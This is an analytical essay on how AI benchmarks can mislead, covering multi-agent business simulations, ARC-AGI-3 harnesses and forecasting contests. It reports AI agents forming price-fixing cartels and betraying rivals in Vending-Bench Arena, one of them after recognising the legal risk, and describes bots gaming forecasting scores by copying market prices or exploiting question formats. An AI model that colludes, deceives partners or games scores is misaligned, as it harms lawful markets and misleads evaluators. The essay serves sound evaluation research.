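Harness effects can be small when a model already follows the rules. Yang and colleagues gave three models a harness with extra tools for browsing and searching code, and their places on the human ladders changed by at most two rungs. Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fairer, but that harness can still suit some models better than others. Testing the models with two harnesses shows whether their ranking depends on the harness.

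### Price-fixing between competing agents

In games with more than two players, some can cooperate against the rest or against the purpose of the test. Agents have done this in business simulations run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the single-player version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, managing stock, prices and suppliers. The score is averaged over five runs. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, so they can undercut each other's prices.

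Agents can also agree not to compete on price. Suppose two agents buy drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and a price war pushes the selling price down to $1.60. Each earns $10 on 100 bottles. If they agree to charge $2.15 and still sell 100 bottles each, each earns $65. Their profits are more than six times as high, although neither has become better at choosing stock or finding suppliers.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. In a later test against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten, so this is only moderate evidence that Fable 5 colludes more. Andon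 Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with the other agents much more often.

Some agents then betrayed their partners. Reece (2026), a blogger, quotes TechCrunch's account of a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then immediately set its own price at $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that over the whole test, Opus 5 broke truces with rivals 11 times, GPT twice and Kimi once. Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

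If the score is meant to show how much money an agent can make by any means, an agent that forms a successful cartel deserves a high score. But that score would mislead a company choosing an agent to run a lawful business. The score also depends on the rivals, since an agent that proposes cartels earns more among agents that accept them. A developer that trained an agent to maximise profit in such an arena would reward it for collusion. Testers could deduct profits made through any collusive agreements they detect, but agents might then collude less obviously, so testers would still have to read the transcripts.

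Cooperation in a multiplayer game can be legitimate. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) tests bargaining in a game where players need each other's resources, so good trades benefit both sides. Players negotiate, turn resources into more valuable ones, and bid in sealed auctions for long-term assets. When the same model controls every player, the researchers score it by how much value the players create. When different models play together, the researchers give them relative ratings.

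Using both scores is sensible because they measure different things. A generous model could create a lot of value with copies of itself but lose out to a hard bargainer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash created the most value when playing with copies of themselves, while the fairly recent GLM-4.7 did badly. However, the relative ratings are based on only 20 games. Even if two models had met in all 20, the margin of error on their win rate would be about 22 percentage points, so small gaps between those ratings mean little.

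### Does strength at games predict anything else?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the abilities needed for games apply directly to real decisions, such as financial strategy and disaster response. They don't test this, and their results give some reason to doubt it, because strength at one game was often a poor guide to strength at another. The rank correlation is only 0.16 between chess and poker, across the ten models that played both, compared with 0.21 between poker and Werewolf and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf. With only eight to ten models, these figures are very uncertain, and the chess and poker result is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. The researchers conclude that different games test different kinds of strategic skill.

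A model's results can differ even within one game. GPT-5 mini was the worst poker player in Game Arena by a wide margin, but in CodeClash it ranked second of eight at writing programs that play poker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall in CodeClash but ninth of 11 in Game Arena chess. Neither the chess nor the poker rankings in Game Arena would have been a good way to choose a programming model.

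Training for a game could weaken the connection further. Stockfish is far stronger at chess than any person and can't do anything else. If a developer trained a language model on millions of chess positions, the model might gain hundreds of rating points without getting better at other work. Stronger opponents would not expose this task-type overfitting, because the model really would be better at chess.

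Practice on games can also bring broader benefits, as it did in the GlyphBench experiment. To find out what a rise in a model's game rating means, testers would have to measure the model's performance on other work before and after the training that produced the rise.

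## Interactive worlds with unknown rules

Developers know the rules of chess and poker in advance, so they can prepare a model for either game. Some test makers try to prevent this by putting an agent in a small world it has never seen, without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to work out both by acting and watching what changes, and then reach the goal.

The main test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 as the interactive successor to its grid puzzles. When it announced a milestone prize, the Foundation wrote that because it keeps some games hidden, "these games can't be memorized". Six months after the launch, the best score on hidden games had risen from 0.5% to 99.9%.

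### How the games work

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. In one public game, ls20, the agent has to discover that an object changes the shape of a key and that the exit opens only for the right shape. Later levels add energy refills and coloured keys.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the designers kept outside knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go", and the designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games. They also compared their games with each other, and treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

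The Foundation scores each level by comparing the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)².

If people need 10 actions to finish a level, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap prevents a few very fast levels from making up for unfinished ones. Later levels count for more, with level 3 worth three times as much as level 1. In a game with six levels, an agent that finishes the first four at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 12%.

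This scoring makes blind trial and error nearly worthless, but only moves in the game count as actions. An agent's score doesn't drop if it thinks for an hour or tests thousands of moves in a simulator it has written.

The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 100% is doing much better than an average person.

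There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The Foundation made the private games harder than the public ones. It also made them deliberately different, because it had concluded that developers had overfitted to its grid puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 has a fixed list of 135 games and a top score, so it is not open-ended. It protects against gaming in much the same way as any held-out test set.

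### The 2025 preview

The Foundation tested the idea with six games in the summer of 2025, three public and three private. Leading language models scored 0% in the first trials. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, the winning entry completed 18 private levels and scored 12.58%, and the runner-up completed 13 and scored 6.71%.

The third-place entry used no language model and had no prior training. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that divides the screen into coloured shapes, tries the ones that look most like buttons, and records which screen each action leads to. When it has tried everything promising on one screen, it takes the shortest known route to a screen with untested actions.

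The program completed 12 private levels in the official run, where a bug sometimes trapped it in a loop. After fixing the bug, Rudakov and colleagues ran it five times for eight hours each, and it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. In a shorter comparison with 4,000 actions per game, an agent choosing actions at random completed six private levels and a system built on GPT-4.1 completed five.

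Systematic search could get quite far without understanding the games, because the same action on the same screen always had the same result. The preview ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Under the full test's scoring rule, a program that takes 1,000 actions where people take 20 would earn 0.04% for that level. The designers also checked that random play would almost never solve a level after the easy first one.

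### From the launch to the ceiling

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led on the semi-private games with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*), so a high score on the old grid puzzles did not predict a high score on the new games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below Opus 4.6's score.

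Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results with the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every model, and with a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own methods for preserving the model's memory during a game.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
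| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December scores come from Faisal. They are presumably also for the semi-private games, since the Foundation has said it will never put public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it eventually solved. But the 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 per game, whereas the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per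 attempted game, plus bonuses.

Memorisation of the public games can't easily explain these results, because the private games are different. The semi-private games could in principle have leaked through developers' servers, but there is no evidence that any developer trained on them.

The competition helps check this explanation because its entries run offline, on games the Foundation guards closely. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. That is lower than Astra's adapter score, but competitors have to use open models on limited hardware. Frieder, whose entry reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, compressed an open model to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. The entry's agents tested guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Since open models with good software can solve most of the guarded games, leaked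 games probably aren't the main reason scores rose.

### Near the ceiling on the public games

Coding agents reached top scores on the public games before any model came close on the private ones. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) ran agents on the 25 public games in June and July. Each agent could write and run programs and keep files throughout a game.

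The study compared four sets of instructions. The simplest required the agent to keep a written description of how the game seemed to work. The second also required it to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third added repeated prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth also provided tools for checking whether the program reproduced everything the agent had seen so far. The scores are averages over the 25 games. "High" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons.

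| Model and setting | Description only | With simulator | With simplification | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

A better model or more reasoning raised the score in every comparison. Requiring a simulator clearly helped in only one of the four rows. The version with checking always scored highest, but it used about two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the version with only a description.

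Small differences between the versions mean little, because each agent played each game once. In one game, the checking version scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 on xhigh but between 48% and 100% in the other three rows. A 95-point swing in one game moves the average by almost four points, which is more than the gap between the best and second-best versions in two rows.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly updated software, the checking version scored about 99% and completed all 183 levels. At the highest reasoning setting, it used 7,758 actions, versus 17,135 for the human baseline. The version with only a description also completed every level at that setting and scored 96.0%, so a strong model didn't need the checking version's extra features to finish the levels.

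Rodionov warns that this shows saturation of only the public set. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included them. The study hid the games' names and cut off web search, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance. Astra's later score on the semi-private games makes it more plausible that the agents had real skill. It doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol's agents would have done on those games, since Astra is a newer model and used different software.

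Other near-perfect scores on the public games also need careful interpretation. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran one model on every game, used a stronger model or setting to rerun the games where it scored below 80%, and kept the higher score for each. This is a form of best-of-N selection. If an agent wins a game half the time and otherwise scores zero, a single run averages 50%, but the better of two runs averages 75%. Zeng and colleagues disclose the rule, and a user with time might also retry and keep the better result, but the human testers played each game only once.

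NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the model's official score on the semi-private games, but outside teams can test their own systems only on the public games, which are easier. Some of the 70-point gain may therefore come from easier games rather than from the agent system.

### How large is the gap between public and private games?

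Few published results allow a direct comparison. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This 5.5-point gap could easily be noise, even though it is a large relative drop. If a model's scores on individual games have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between 25 public and 55 semi-private games is about nine points.

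Even a reliable gap between public and private scores would not by itself show overfitting, because the private games are harder by design. Comparing each agent with a human baseline removes some of the difference in difficulty, but harder games also stop more agents from finishing. The Foundation could separate difficulty from overfitting by publishing its human testers' average scores on both sets. If people's scores dropped by a similar proportion, difficulty would be the likely cause. If people did about as well on both sets and models did much worse on the private one, that would suggest models had benefited from exposure to the public games.

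The graph-search program, the other system with results on both sets, completed a median of 14 public levels and 16 private ones in the preview, so there is no sign that it was tuned too closely to the public games. But each set had only three games, too few to reveal a moderate gap.

### Which harnesses should count?

GPT-5.6 Sol scores between 13% and 99% on the same 25 public games, depending on the software around it. The choice of software affects scores more than any other choice in the test, so the organisers have to decide which software is fair.

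At the launch, the Foundation allowed no harness beyond a short common prompt, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of people who had designed a system for the test. To show how far tailoring can go, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

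This is mixed evidence on whether such harnesses carry over to unseen games, though the Foundation took it as clear evidence that they don't. The researchers had not designed the harness for either game, yet it worked very well on one of them, so at least part of it was general.

OpenAI objected that the standard harness withheld the model's earlier private reasoning, which models can normally use. The harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gains from a higher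 score, but it uses the same two settings in its own products and offers them to any customer.

Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes his rule, which bars harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings available to all users. Since September the Foundation has published scores with both the standard harness and the provider adapter. Custom systems can still enter the competition, and outside teams can also send general-purpose systems to a separate community leaderboard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* says the ARC-AGI-3 scores there are self-reported and come from the public games.

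The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. People remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a test that erases a model's thoughts puts it at an odd disadvantage when compared with humans. Astra's results suggest that this disadvantage is large. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting with the adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, where it did better with reasoning turned off than with a little of it.

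The standard harness treats all developers alike, and it still separates the leading models, which the adapter scores no longer do. But the remaining differences may largely reflect how well each model writes notes to itself, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon solve nearly everything when they can keep their reasoning. Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may also be within the margin of error, which is about 15 points if scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 points, or somewhat less if both models fail on the same games.

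Scores from systems that write code are harder to interpret. In another harness, Astra built maze solvers and models of patrolling guards for a single game. A customer would want an agent to use this ability. But the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats such scores as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

Banning tailored harnesses also doesn't stop a developer from training the model itself on imitation games, and the Foundation can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Such training would probably still raise scores on the private games, which have new rules but share the grid, colours, controls and sequence of levels with the public ones. Nobody has shown that the leading models were trained this way, but nobody can rule it out from the scores.

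The Foundation doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. It notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It is developing ARC-AGI-4, a test of whether AI can come up with new ideas, for early 2027.

### Pokémon, NetHack, Minecraft and Factorio

Long video games have the opposite combination of familiar rules and a world too large to exhaust quickly. Minecraft and Factorio come closest to being open-ended because players can keep building for as long as they like. NetHack, a dungeon game, has a final goal but generates a new dungeon for each game. Pokémon has a fixed map and story that take a person dozens of hours to finish.

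Testers have to choose what to score, and each choice rewards something slightly different. In Minecraft they can count the kinds of items an agent makes or check whether it reaches a milestone such as finding a diamond. In Factorio they can add up the value of what the agent's factory produces. In Pokémon they usually track badges, story events and the number of steps the agent needed. NetHack keeps its own score, but an agent can raise it by killing weak monsters near the entrance without getting closer to finishing the game.

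Production in Factorio has no obvious maximum, so scores can keep rising even after every leading agent can build a working factory. Differences in score can then mostly reflect how long each agent ran. A fixed limit on game time makes the comparison fairer but also puts a practical ceiling on scores.

All four games have detailed guides online, and language models have almost certainly trained on some of them. A model trained on a Pokémon walkthrough can recall which town comes next and which attacks work against which opponents. It still has to find its way around the screen and carry out a plan over thousands of moves, so finishing the game is evidence of persistence and planning, but weak evidence that the model can discover rules. Memorised maps are useless in NetHack because its dungeons are random, but advice about monsters and items still applies.

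Newer games reduce this advantage. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could still have read years of advice about the first Slay the Spire, though not a guide to that challenge. One win also doesn't show how often the model loses. Testers could measure how much guides help by changing the rules of a known game, for example by swapping the effects of common items, and comparing the results with those from the original version.

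Knowing other games can hurt an agent's performance. Rodionov describes an ARC Prize analysis of 160 records from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which agents sometimes mistook an ARC-AGI-3 game for a familiar one and applied the wrong ideas to it.

There is little evidence that progress in these long games carries over to other work. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, yet it scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI took this mismatch as a sign of a problem with the harness, and was partly right. But even with its reasoning preserved, the model scored 38.3% on the easier public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. It did far better as a coding agent. Its success at Pokémon evidently did not predict how well it would play unfamiliar games, and the harness mattered more than anything a tester could have learned from the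 Pokémon result.

Claims of generality in game research can also refer to the training method instead of the trained agent. Rudakov and colleagues cite the Dreamer family of programs, which mastered over 150 tasks, from Atari games to Minecraft, with the same settings. But Dreamer trained a separate agent for each task, so an agent that had learned Minecraft could not then play an Atari game.

The GlyphBench experiment found some transfer from short games to reasoning problems. A similar experiment with Minecraft or Factorio would be much more expensive, because a single attempt at a long game can take days. Many of the best-known results are therefore streams of a single run, with a harness built for that game. They can't show whether a newer model did better because it was more capable, had better software or was lucky.

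## Tests whose answers do not exist yet

Questions about future events offer the strongest protection against contamination. If a model predicts how many vehicles Tesla will deliver next quarter, its developer can't have trained it on the answer, because nobody knows it yet. Refreshed question sets work only if maintainers replace questions faster than developers train on them, but a forecasting test works as long as the maintainers collect every prediction before the event. Useful information other than the answer may already exist, though, such as betting odds on the event.

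### How testers collect and score forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a forecasting test for AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the test's public code and data, describes rounds of 500 questions. Half come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their probability, such as Polymarket. A program generates the rest from templates and databases. One example is whether armed conflict will increase in a particular region. For each market question, entrants also see the market's price from ten days before the deadline, which can be read as a probability. Entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions, and the testers fill any gaps with forecasts of 50%.

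After the events, the testers calculate a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty and converts them to an index on which higher is better and constant answers of 50% score about 50.

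The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for forecasting bots built on language models. Metaculus reports that 173 bots competed in the spring 2026 season. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. The organisers cancelled 30 of the 327 questions. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the remaining questions. They had three days for each one, and the organisers hid their forecasts from the bots.

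To compare bots with professionals, Metaculus combines the forecasts of each group and calculates, for each question,

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability),

using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 66% and the professionals 60%, the bots gain 9.5 points. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't answer, so luck in qualifying doesn't carry over to the comparison.

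### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best bots are now about as accurate as the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score for each season. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
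| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A score of −0.26 means a difference of about a quarter of one percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten (p = 0.935). In summer, individual professionals still held the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, compared with nine in spring.

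People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, an AI from the start-up Preseen came third behind two people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says such contests involve "a heavy dose of luck". On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points and a person was second with 621, according to standings reproduced in De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but the standings are public. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, and no AI had won the Cup before.

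ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the best model in an earlier edition, GPT-4.5, scored worse than the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters (p = 0.41).

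The human data in this comparison is old and limited. The superforecasters gave their answers once, in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had been settled. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, instead of discussing questions in teams as they normally do. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also warns that its comparison grows less reliable with time. FutureEval's fresh human forecasts are better evidence that the gap has closed.

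These tests can distinguish strong forecasters from weak ones. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the top ten. But the differences near the top are too small to measure. In spring, the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, and the 95% interval for each was about 8.5 points wide. Even the comparison between teams had a margin of error of 3.6 points on 99 questions, so confirming a one-point lead would take about 1,300 questions.

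A high rank doesn't show which language model is best either, because bots also contain software for searching and combining forecasts. In spring, Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots the same basic instructions. The best of them used GPT-5.1 and came only 18th overall. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software improves a bot about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model.

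Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' ForecastBench index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions settled so far, and newer questions had raised that average.

### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

The Brier score rewards honesty on average. If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster reports p, the expected score is

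(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The first part is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants the best average score should report what they believe.

A prize for first place can reward exaggerated forecasts. For example, a contest might have ten questions about next year's policies, all of which depend on one election. All ten answers are yes if the favoured party wins, which has a 70% chance, and no otherwise. Honest forecasts of 70% have an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Forecasts of 95% have a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27. But when the favoured party wins, the exaggerator scores 0.0025 and the honest forecaster scores 0.09, so the exaggerator comes first seven times in ten.

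The shared cause makes this possible. If the ten events were independent, each with a 70% chance, the exaggerator would need at least nine of them to happen, and the probability of that would be only 15%. With 100 independent events, the probability would fall below 1%. Adding more questions about the same election wouldn't reduce the exaggerator's chances.

The best strategy also depends on the other entrants. If ten bots all forecast 95%, they share the prize when the favoured party wins, so each gets 7% of it on average. An eleventh bot that forecasts 5% takes the whole prize 30% of the time, even though its forecasts are terrible.

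In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) quote the winner of a 2022 contest who thought this way, structuring the answers "to maximize my probability of winning". They have no evidence that language models deliberately do the same, and the models they discuss were not very consistent from one question to another. But a leaderboard can favour exaggeration without anyone intending it. If many bots have different biases, the one whose bias happens to match the year's main event will probably come first, and customers may then choose it.

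Metaculus gives less weight to some questions that are likely to turn out the same way. In spring, removing the weights left the same ten bots at the top and only switched eighth and tenth place, so linked questions probably didn't decide who did well. Weights limit how much one event can affect the total, but an entrant can still gamble on that event. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods, starting far enough apart that one election doesn't affect them all. A contest could also remove the incentive to gamble by paying each entrant according to its score, with no bonus for rank.

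### Copying the crowd

A model can get a respectable score on ForecastBench by submitting the market price it is shown instead of making its own forecast. Dominus calculates that this would earn 70.9 on the index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. ForecastBench's own basic models typically score 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent skill therefore comes from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

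Dominus then tested 527 entries and found that 442 were reliably less accurate than the market. None was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The article describes this as losing to "the price they were handed", but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one entrants were shown, and more accurate. The entries compare less badly with the price they were shown, but 204 of the 273 on the leaderboard still did no better than an entry that simply copied it.

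Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Dominus argues that these two need no correction for multiple tests because other people had already singled them out. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute had singled it out for its high rank on largely the same data.

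Good Judgment reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. That strongly suggests copying but doesn't prove it, since two accurate forecasters will usually agree. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. The system's written reasoning described relying heavily on market-based trackers.

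Using the market price is sensible if the aim is an accurate probability, but it becomes benchmark gaming when people treat the score as evidence of independent judgement. A customer who can already see the price gains nothing from a copy of it. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much the system improves on it. ForecastBench comes close to this on market questions because it subtracts the market's Brier score, but readers need to know that a system that adds nothing to the market's forecast scores about 71.

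FutureEval prevents direct copying by hiding the professionals' forecasts. Bots can still look up odds on similar questions elsewhere, and some of the tournament's numerical questions have also appeared on Metaculus's main site.

### Entering many bots and choosing questions

A developer who can enter several bots can have them bet on different outcomes. In the election example, one bot could forecast 95% on all ten questions and another 5%. One of them is certain to get an excellent score, and the developer can advertise that one. If the questions depended on three unrelated causes, eight bots would cover every combination of outcomes. This is best-of-N selection, but it doesn't require private testing.

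Entering more than one bot is also a normal way to compare designs. Preseen had two bots in FutureEval's top ten in spring, so the two are unlikely to have made opposite bets. ForecastBench allows anonymous teams, so outsiders can't always check who submitted an entry.

Some entrants answer only a few questions. In spring, one FutureEval bot's average score would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, so the bot came 41st.

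Using total scores reduces the advantage of answering only a few questions but doesn't remove the incentive to skip some. FutureEval scores each forecast against those of the other entrants, so a below-average forecast loses points and a skipped question doesn't. A bot that averages +15 on 200 questions about politics and −5 on 97 about prices would get 2,515 points by answering everything and 3,000 by skipping the prices. ForecastBench limits this strategy much more by requiring forecasts on at least 95% of questions.

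Bots can also exploit the way a question is set up. Metaculus once asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month and let entrants spread their probability over a continuous range, even though the answer had to be a whole number. Some bots put all their probability in narrow spikes on whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving their forecasts. People couldn't easily do this because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to a list of separate values when it notices the problem.

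### Testing forecasters on the past

A developer who wants to compare two versions of a bot this week cannot wait months for results. Many researchers therefore use backtests, in which a model answers questions about past events as if they had not happened yet. A backtest gives instant results, but the answers already exist, so contamination is possible again.

Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way. Questions written from news reports after the events can contain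 other clues. On one such set, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

Search engines also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known during the pandemic. The pages may all have been old, but later events had probably affected how the search engine ranked them. In other cases, the supposed date of a page was wrong.

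A model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff. A GPT-4o model with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it did not know when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model could have guessed, because newspapers had discussed a November meeting in advance, so this isn't proof. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by using only events that happen after the model's release.

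The Financial Times comparison was a backtest too. Its controls for training cutoffs address what the model learned in training, but a reliable result also requires a search system that returns only material available at the time.

### Trading for profit

Trading contests test forecasts by giving each model the same starting sum, letting it trade for a fixed period, and ranking the models by their final balances. Nobody has to judge the answers, and there is no reason to expect a profit from forecasts that merely match the market price. Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading on prediction markets as the final check on a forecasting system.

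Short contests are mostly luck, however. If six models with no skill trade independently, and their returns over the contest have a standard deviation of 20%, the winner will gain 25% on average, and there is a 65% chance that at least one model gains more than 20%. A reader who sees only the winner's return could mistake it for skill.

Trading skill takes years to distinguish from luck. A trader who beats cash by 20% a year on average, with a yearly standard deviation of 20%, would be exceptionally good. Over two weeks, the average gain over cash is about 0.8% and the standard deviation about 4%, so this trader has only a 58% chance of finishing ahead. The trader would need almost four years of such results to make chance an unlikely explanation.

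With six entrants, a model without skill still comes first one time in six, so a win is weak evidence that it has skill. With 50, a given model is much less likely to win by luck, but the winner's return will be more inflated, at about 45% on average in the same example.

Ranking models by their returns also rewards reckless bets. A model that borrows heavily to buy in a rising market may beat a more careful one, then lose everything when the market falls. Investors therefore often divide average returns by their variability, which penalises large gambles. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve the shortage of data, since a model can have two calm and profitable weeks by chance. Repeating the contest in different market conditions is a better check.

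### The price of waiting

A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters. A preliminary ranking is available after about ten days, but it covers only questions generated from databases. By the time longer-term questions have answers, the developer may have replaced the model.

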